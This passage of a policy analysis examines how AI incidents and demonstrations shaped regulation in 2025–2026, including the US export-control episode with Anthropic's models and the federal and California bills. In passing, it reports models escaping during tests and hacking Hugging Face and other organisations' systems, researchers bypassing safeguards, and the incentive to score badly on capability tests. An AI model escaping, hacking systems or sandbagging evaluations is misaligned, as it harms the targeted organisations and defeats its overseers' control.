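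Hostility to AI is the hardest condition to meet. AlphaGo and DeepSeek R1 didn't meet it, because the alarm they caused led governments to spend more on AI. Hostility is necessary for the post's goal, which is to stop the development of more capable general AI. Passing a law on incident reporting or outside audits would require much less hostility.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that any AI disaster people survive will probably involve a fairly weak system, and that companies could then argue that the solution is a smarter system. The website also notes that the world did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID-19, even though many experts thought a laboratory leak possible. President Trump did order a pause in federal funding for such research in May 2025, more than five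 years after the pandemic began. The website's example of a shock that people did exploit is the September 11 attacks, after which officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government were able to go to war.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues more generally that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event, so one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug. Elmore agrees that people need to know beforehand what an event would mean. ChatGPT alarmed her enough to change careers because she had already thought about what a machine that could converse would imply. In her hypothetical example, an AI kills thousands of intensive-care patients. Hospitals at first blame power cuts and faulty updates, and by the time anyone finds the cause, most people have lost interest.

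Elmore thinks advocates should make the same effort to persuade people whether or not a shock is coming. One commenter replied that they should also have finished proposals ready, build relationships with officials, and avoid claims that would damage their credibility before a shock arrives. The history of AI law supports the advice about proposals. The EU was already negotiating a bill when ChatGPT appeared, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act reused text that Congress had failed to pass years earlier. The advice about protecting credibility is more doubtful, since SB 1047 failed publicly and still led to SB 53.

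### Who gains when a window opens

Companies can prepare too, and they usually have more money and staff than campaigners. In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (2024), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, researchers at universities in Singapore, argue that generative AI has strengthened the largest technology companies. They treat ChatGPT's launch and the rapid spread of similar products as a focusing event that sped up an existing concentration of power. They use a version of Kingdon's theory with an added stream for technology. In their account, large companies dominate that stream because they own the digital infrastructure and platforms. This position lets the companies influence which problems governments notice, which solutions look workable and how the politics develops.

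A follow-up paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026), applies Kingdon's idea of the policy entrepreneur to these companies and describes them as active in every stream and at every stage of policymaking. The researchers had expected more clashes between companies and governments than they found, according to *Big tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, a feature from the National University of Singapore.

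Plenty of evidence shows that companies are more present in AI policymaking. *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady's analysis for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of US federal lobbyists now work on AI. Companies' share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI has nearly tripled since 2017–2018.

It is harder to show that ChatGPT increased the industry's power. The Singapore study interprets events through a theory and has no comparison case to show what would have happened without ChatGPT. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry's influence as having grown over the past decade, which suggests that much of the growth came before ChatGPT. Lobbying is also a poor measure of success, because companies lobby hardest when they expect rules they dislike. The EU and California both adopted frontier rules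 despite industry resistance, but only after weakening them in ways that companies had sought. ChatGPT probably gave companies more say over the content of the rules than over whether rules were adopted.

### Demonstrations staged for officials

Advocates who don't want to wait for a warning event can stage a demonstration, as Senator Blumenthal did when he opened a 2023 hearing with a clone of his voice. CivAI, a non-profit founded that year, builds interactive software that lets people try out what AI can do, and has given more than 100 briefings on subjects such as deepfakes and fraud against the elderly. Its audiences have included NIST staff, state lawmakers from across the country and a Texas House committee, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. A security official in Arizona then repeated CivAI's demonstration for election officials in the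 state's 15 counties. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy brought researchers to a House office building to show their systems to members of Congress and staff (*CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress*, 2025).

The campaign group ControlAI relies more on talking to lawmakers. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). More than 110 British lawmakers had joined its campaign to recognise superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a national security threat. ControlAI recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50, because supporters began to introduce colleagues.

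The campaign has led to debates in the House of Lords and a Labour MP's bill to ban superintelligence. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out that bills of this kind very rarely become law. ControlAI's figures can't show how many lawmakers the briefings persuaded, since those who agree to a meeting may already be sympathetic.

Staged demonstrations are not focusing events in Birkland's sense, because their organisers control them. This control is useful because organisers can choose the audience and present a remedy alongside the danger. But a sceptical official can dismiss a staged danger as contrived more easily than they can dismiss a real accident.

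### Do demonstrations change minds?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI demonstration changes legislators' beliefs or votes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence about officials. It reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Other AI products and extensive news coverage also appeared in the same year, so the surveys cannot isolate ChatGPT's effect.

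Experiments on the public have mostly used text. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read a forecast that AI would replace many workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read nothing about timing. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for limits on automation, retraining or a universal basic income, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people found it more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

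More vivid methods can have larger effects. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested software that helps people write a story about their own lives under different policies. Its two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 participants, concerned science funding and satellite cybersecurity, not risks from AI. Compared with reading an expert's account, the personal stories made the risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But they changed policy attitudes by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites, so making a risk feel close doesn't reliably produce support for a policy.

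People who know little about AI risk may change their views more readily than those who already know the subject. After a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the average estimate of existential risk among 89 attendees rose by six percentage points, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Most attendees did not change their answer, and those who knew little about the subject accounted for much of the rise. The study had no control group, and people who attend such an event are not typical of the public.

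A real incident may persuade people who aren't persuaded by forecasts. In late July 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals. Warnings from AI executives persuaded the liberals fairly well but not the conservatives. In August the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure. The firm had also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random.

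But even in July, participants had supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Advocates who hope that a shock will win over the public may therefore be focusing on the wrong problem. A shock could still make AI important enough to voters that politicians fear ignoring it, but none of these studies measures that.

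### Rules written before the alarm

Legislators could depend less on alarm by deciding in advance what should happen when AI reaches a certain ability. The law would define the ability, name who tests for it, and set out duties that begin once a model passes the test. For example, a developer might have to tighten its security as soon as a model could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, without legislators having to hold another vote in the weeks after the discovery.

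In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues support part of this idea. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They argue that safety policy should respond to demonstrated abilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Governments would therefore need access to models before release and staff able to test them.

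The RAND researchers also want governments to choose triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people will dispute a threshold's significance when a model crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They add that policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone, which fairly describes Congress but not the EU or China after ChatGPT.

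A trigger that only prompts a review leaves officials free to do nothing, so they may still need public pressure to act. Likewise, a British amendment from March 2026, drafted with ControlAI's help, would give the government the power in advance to order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, but a minister would still have to decide to use it.

Some laws already contain a cruder automatic trigger, the amount of computation used in training. South Korea's duties for very large models took effect before any model met all the conditions, so companies knew the rules before they had to follow them. But computation is a poor guide to ability, as DeepSeek showed. Tests of ability also have problems. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years and that developers can tune models to score well on them. A company might also want its model to score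 badly if a high score brought new duties.

Writing a rule in advance doesn't protect it from politics either. In 2024 the EU set a date for its rules on high-risk uses of AI to take effect, then postponed them before that date. But because the law was already in place, opponents of the rules had to get an amendment through the EU's institutions, when otherwise they would only have had to block a new law.

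## Government responses to the most capable models of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump told officials to define a level of hacking ability above which the government would ask to examine an AI model before its release. Ten days later his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that people were already using. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked, never stopped a release.

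### Mythos and the June order

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was probably the main cause of the order. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic at first gave only selected users access to it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from a liberal think tank, dates the start of the policy process to that announcement. The order names no model, so the link is inferred from the order's timing and its almost exclusive focus on cybersecurity.

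Mythos was a capability demonstration without victims, but it pointed to more definite targets than ChatGPT had, because anyone who runs a hospital or a bank can picture a break-in. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out that since 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release. It cited a proposal by the policy analysts Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that companies share any model with substantially new abilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The institute opposed going further because it thought any regulatory choke point would become a political tool.

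The first version of the order, a draft from May, gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Trump then called off a signing ceremony when technology executives were already at the White House. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he feared such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

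Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

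### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which was available only to approved users, but more safeguards against misuse. Researchers soon found a way around some of these safeguards. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, reportedly told the government about the problem.

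On June 12, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationalities.

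Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had turned up only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. It added that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly every new model. The government did not publish its tests, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

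Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary publicly celebrated the June letter. But revenge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well.

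### The legal powers

American export law covers information as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without consulting the public. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

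Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds for the letter to Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

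Both grounds are open to challenge. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that its members thought the department lacked this power. A regulation about the intelligence services of particular countries is also an odd basis for a rule that covers all foreigners. Rozenshtein found the department's authority plausible for a model's weights but doubtful for ordinary remote use.

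An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had skipped the notice and interagency review that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

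### The models' return and the limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

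As the controls ended, Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its frontier models before release, to assign research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). No regulation required these commitments.

Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release the model to everyone but changed the launch at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

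### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026), vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare. He made the fuller case in the center's August article, where he concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But he argues that the steps together amount to one, because the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

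The table compares some usual features of licensing with the order's text and with the events that followed.

| Feature of licensing | Executive order | Events of June and July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need permission to release a model | No | Anthropic needed an export licence, but only after release; OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request |
| Officials can block a model | No | Yes, for foreign users, which in practice meant everyone |
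| The same rules apply to every developer | In principle, above a classified threshold | No; officials dealt with two companies separately |
| Officials publish their criteria | No | No |

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for Conner's argument. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. If a company risks a sudden ban by declining to take part, its participation is hardly voluntary.

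Just Security has argued that courts would quickly strike down compulsory licensing under the order, because the order cites no statute authorising it. This is a good reason to take the disclaimer seriously as law, but it doesn't answer Conner's argument about practice. The pressure on companies came from export law, which is statutory, and OpenAI complied with a request that it could in theory have refused.

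The claim fits the industry as a whole less well. Two cases in one summer barely amount to a system, and both companies were able to offer their models widely within weeks. The framework agencies later wrote under the order excludes open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It is also unclear how the government treated later models, because it has not published its decisions.

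The arrangement gives developers less certainty than licensing, under which a company normally knows that its permission lasts unless it breaks a condition. Anthropic had worked with the US government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards, but it lost the right to offer the model three days after release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this an arbitrary, after-the-fact form of licensing.

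### How long the American system could last

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for information about it in September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner still could not tell which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

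The order and the framework are as fragile as Biden's order was, and secrecy makes them easier to abandon. Campaigners and journalists can compare the old and new texts when the government weakens a published rule, but they may never learn that officials have relaxed a secret threshold.

The power behind the June letter is more durable than the framework because it comes from a statute. A later administration could use it the same way unless Congress or the courts narrow it, so companies may keep showing their models to officials even if the framework lapses. But no administration has to use the power, and one friendlier to a developer could ignore the same danger.

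Trump also signed an accord with six AI companies on September 29, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Biden also obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023.

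Conner, Rozenshtein and Anthropic all want Congress to replace these arrangements with law. Conner would give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule him. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. Its support is notable because the lack of such a process had just hurt it, though that also gives it an obvious interest in limiting the government's discretion.

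By the four-question test, the American response to Mythos has not yet produced durable safety regulation. Officials paid attention and had a proposal ready, but the only binding restriction on a developer applied to one company and lasted eighteen days. The two-year period ends in April 2028, and a statute passed before then could still change the result.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December

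On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The discovery therefore doesn't meet Birkland's condition that policymakers and the public learn of a focusing event at the same time. The companies are withholding the exact dates, so it is unclear how much earlier the government knew. Anthropic had handled less dangerous results differently in July, when it published two cryptographic attacks found with Mythos Preview. Neither affected systems in use.

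Birkland's condition matters because officials and companies have no time to agree on an explanation or a remedy when an event surprises everyone. In this case they had an explanation and a remedy. When the NSA called on December 2 for faster upgrades to cryptography, eight large technology companies endorsed the call, and the replacement standards already existed. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved up their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

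Despite the head start, the government's message was unclear. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information in its notice. The same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged that week as investors tried to work out what the warnings meant.

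The companies' December 5 statement was partly an attempt to calm people down, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The White House circulated it with a statement by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who said the companies must act responsibly, as they had promised in the September accord. Clayton relied on this voluntary promise because he had little else to cite.

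None of these official statements placed a new duty on AI developers. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Telling the government first was probably the safer choice, since it gave defenders time to prepare and kept the methods from attackers. The political drawback is that the two companies whose models created the problem helped decide what legislators and the public would hear about it, and no outsider can yet check their account of how serious it is.

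### Responses in other countries

The European Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. It needed the company's consent because it could not enforce the AI Act's rules on such models until August. The American letter of June 12 then cut off all users, including Europeans. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, raised the concern that decisions about who may use frontier models were moving out of open politics. Since August the Commission has been able to use its AI Act powers, whereas the US government has no comparable statute.

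South Korea's AI Basic Act also applies to foreign developers, but it put little pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 because of its grace period.

On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Lutnick's letter had treated such access as an export. According to ChinaTalk, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, until the final list takes effect. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the controls govern where Chinese technology goes and do not require developers to make it safer. They may be a response more to rivalry with the United States than to what any model can do.

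Other responses were statements, such as a June warning from an alliance of intelligence agencies that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away. The alliance urged company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident. It named no AI company, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US and Chinese governments have the most control over frontier developers.

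Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He cannot require them to do so, and a year is very short for an agreement among governments that disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

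## Congress and California in autumn 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had passed. California's governor had signed two AI bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September. Both bills date from early 2025, so they did not originate as a response to the AI incidents of summer 2026. The incidents do, however, seem to have changed what members of Congress were willing to propose.

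### How the pressure built

The incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than most AI news. During tests, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into three other organisations' systems. They were sudden and harmful, and most legislators, like the public, learned of them from the companies' public statements. But the victims were organisations, whose representatives are less sympathetic witnesses than the families of teenage girls.

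Some legislators still reacted quickly. On July 23, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The same day, three Democrats and three Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

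Work on the FRONTIER Act began before the hack. Its lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had published a draft by June 4 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The hack gave them a reason to revise it, and by late August another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and was pressing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

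Then, in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk surged. A resignation is not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because the person who resigns chooses the day. But Coxon's resignation gave reporters a named insider to quote, which the hack had not.

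ARI and 19 other organisations used both in a letter to Senate leaders on September 16. They asked for compulsory independent audits and government safety standards, and they wanted states to remain free to go further. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Leicht had urged frontier safety advocates to build such alliances before a shock came.

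On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The news came too late to explain the letters and proposals of mid-September. People could cite it to argue either that a company's own checks can work or that the public should not have to depend on them.

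### Two readings of the same week

On September 9, OpenAI argued that there was a policy window and asked Congress to pass binding rules before it adjourned. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests, including common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports, and written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Developers would also have to evaluate a model's alignment before deploying it.

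A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November midterm elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably also in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the elections and the start of the new Congress. He planned to seek unanimous consent that day for a narrower bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The House would also have had to pass the bill, which had not become law by early December.

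The other senators named in the Semafor report, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had been working on the subject since 2023, when they outlined a licensing plan. In 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress had not passed that bill or any later version by December 2026 either.

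Also on September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to their leaders, calling the incidents "warning shots" and pointing out that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. The House did take up a bill on data centres' energy costs on September 16, according to the Associated Press. Few voters can tell whether a model escaped from a test, but they can see higher energy costs in their electricity bills.

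Both readings were partly right. One version of Kingdon's theory distinguishes an agenda window from a decision window. The agenda window was open because members of both parties were discussing the problem and had bills to attach to it, but the decision window was closed because party leaders had not given those bills floor time and an election was seven weeks away. Each side also had an interest in its reading. OpenAI wanted Congress to act while its list of demands was fresh, and Kennedy was presenting his bill as the only practical one. Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had used the same argument to create urgency as early as July 23, when he warned that the window "is closing" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

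### From the June draft to the December bills

Congress had failed to pass a law, but the proposals had changed a great deal in six months. The June draft, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, had opponents on both sides before the incidents. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called the override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and a group critical of large technology companies also opposed the draft.

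The July version, which arrived seven weeks later, sorted developers into three groups. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes them:

- Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents.
- Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit.
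- Developers with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, roughly five companies, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continually.

The third group's duty addressed a weakness in Illinois's audit law, under which a developer can pass an audit with an undemanding safety framework. Under the July bill, a verification organisation would judge whether the framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor would check that the company followed it, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. The Commerce Department would license the verification organisations but could intervene directly only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

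This was close to the expert bodies that Leicht, one of the main sceptics of safety advocates' earlier ambitions, had wanted in 2024. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he called the bill "actually worth going for" and said the previous few weeks had strengthened the case for outside evaluation.

The July bill would still have stopped states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, though not how people use them. By December, Trahan had revised it, and there were also two stronger proposals. Hashim and colleagues found that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The table compares the three, based mostly on that account.

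| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No licence, but officials could block a dangerous model | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block release |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
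| Main means of enforcement | Orders to block a model; the July version had fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Refusal of approval | Civil penalties, emergency orders, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |
| Status in early December | No Republican formally on the revised bill | Introduced by one Democratic senator on December 3 | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

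The figure for fines comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July text.

MONITOR would turn the Trump administration's informal control over releases into an explicit licensing system. SAFE would go further in some ways, because its tests would also apply before a company used a model internally. All the summer's incidents happened during testing. SAFE would also let officials require meaningful human oversight of AI development, and Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research.

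The incidents probably explain part of this shift. In her office's announcement of the SAFE outline, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies wrote their own rules while their models hacked other companies. Don Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. But the November elections may explain as much of the shift. Democrats were about to take control, so they had less reason to give up state laws in exchange for Republican votes. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who had led the original bill with her but had not formally joined the new one.

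SAFE would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if the new Congress passed it on its first day in January 2027, those provisions would not apply until July 2028, two years after the Hugging Face hack.

None of these proposals was likely to pass in its existing form. Senator Schiff announced MONITOR on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, a month before the end of that Congress. Many members were also busy that week questioning Nvidia's chief executive about whether the company's chips had reached China. The bills' more realistic purpose was to give the next Congress texts to work from, which is how SB 1047 had helped SB 53 in California.

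### The California bills

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025, about seventeen months before the Hugging Face hack. The incidents therefore cannot have prompted the bills, but they may have influenced some details, since legislators could amend the bills until the session ended on August 31, 2026.

SB 813 concerns independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. McNerney's early version would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a bill to require AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. In these early forms, neither bill would have required developers to hire a certifier or an auditor.

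The two bills mostly regulate the people who check AI companies, so they require much less of developers than any of the three federal proposals. They could still be useful because Illinois will require audits from 2028, and an audit is worth little if the auditor is incompetent or gets most of its income from the developer.

OpenAI supported four California bills that month, on independent evaluation, auditor standards, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. Governor Newsom signed two of them on September 8, according to Stanciuc. SB 813 and AB 1405 match the first two subjects. The day after the signing, OpenAI published its demands to Congress, making California's laws part of its argument for a federal law.

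### What the companies wanted

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described the company's request as a reversal. That is only partly fair, because Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. OpenAI's attitude to state regulation changed more. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, now praised "reverse federalism", in which states build a common set of rules that Congress can later adopt nationally.

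OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). These groups were spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override state laws. The best known, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and later signed the September letter to the Senate.

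Stan argues that these positions are consistent if the company's main concern is who writes the rules. This is plausible, though Brockman's donations are his own and may not reflect OpenAI's policy. By December he and Altman were jointly calling for standards to keep people in control of AI.

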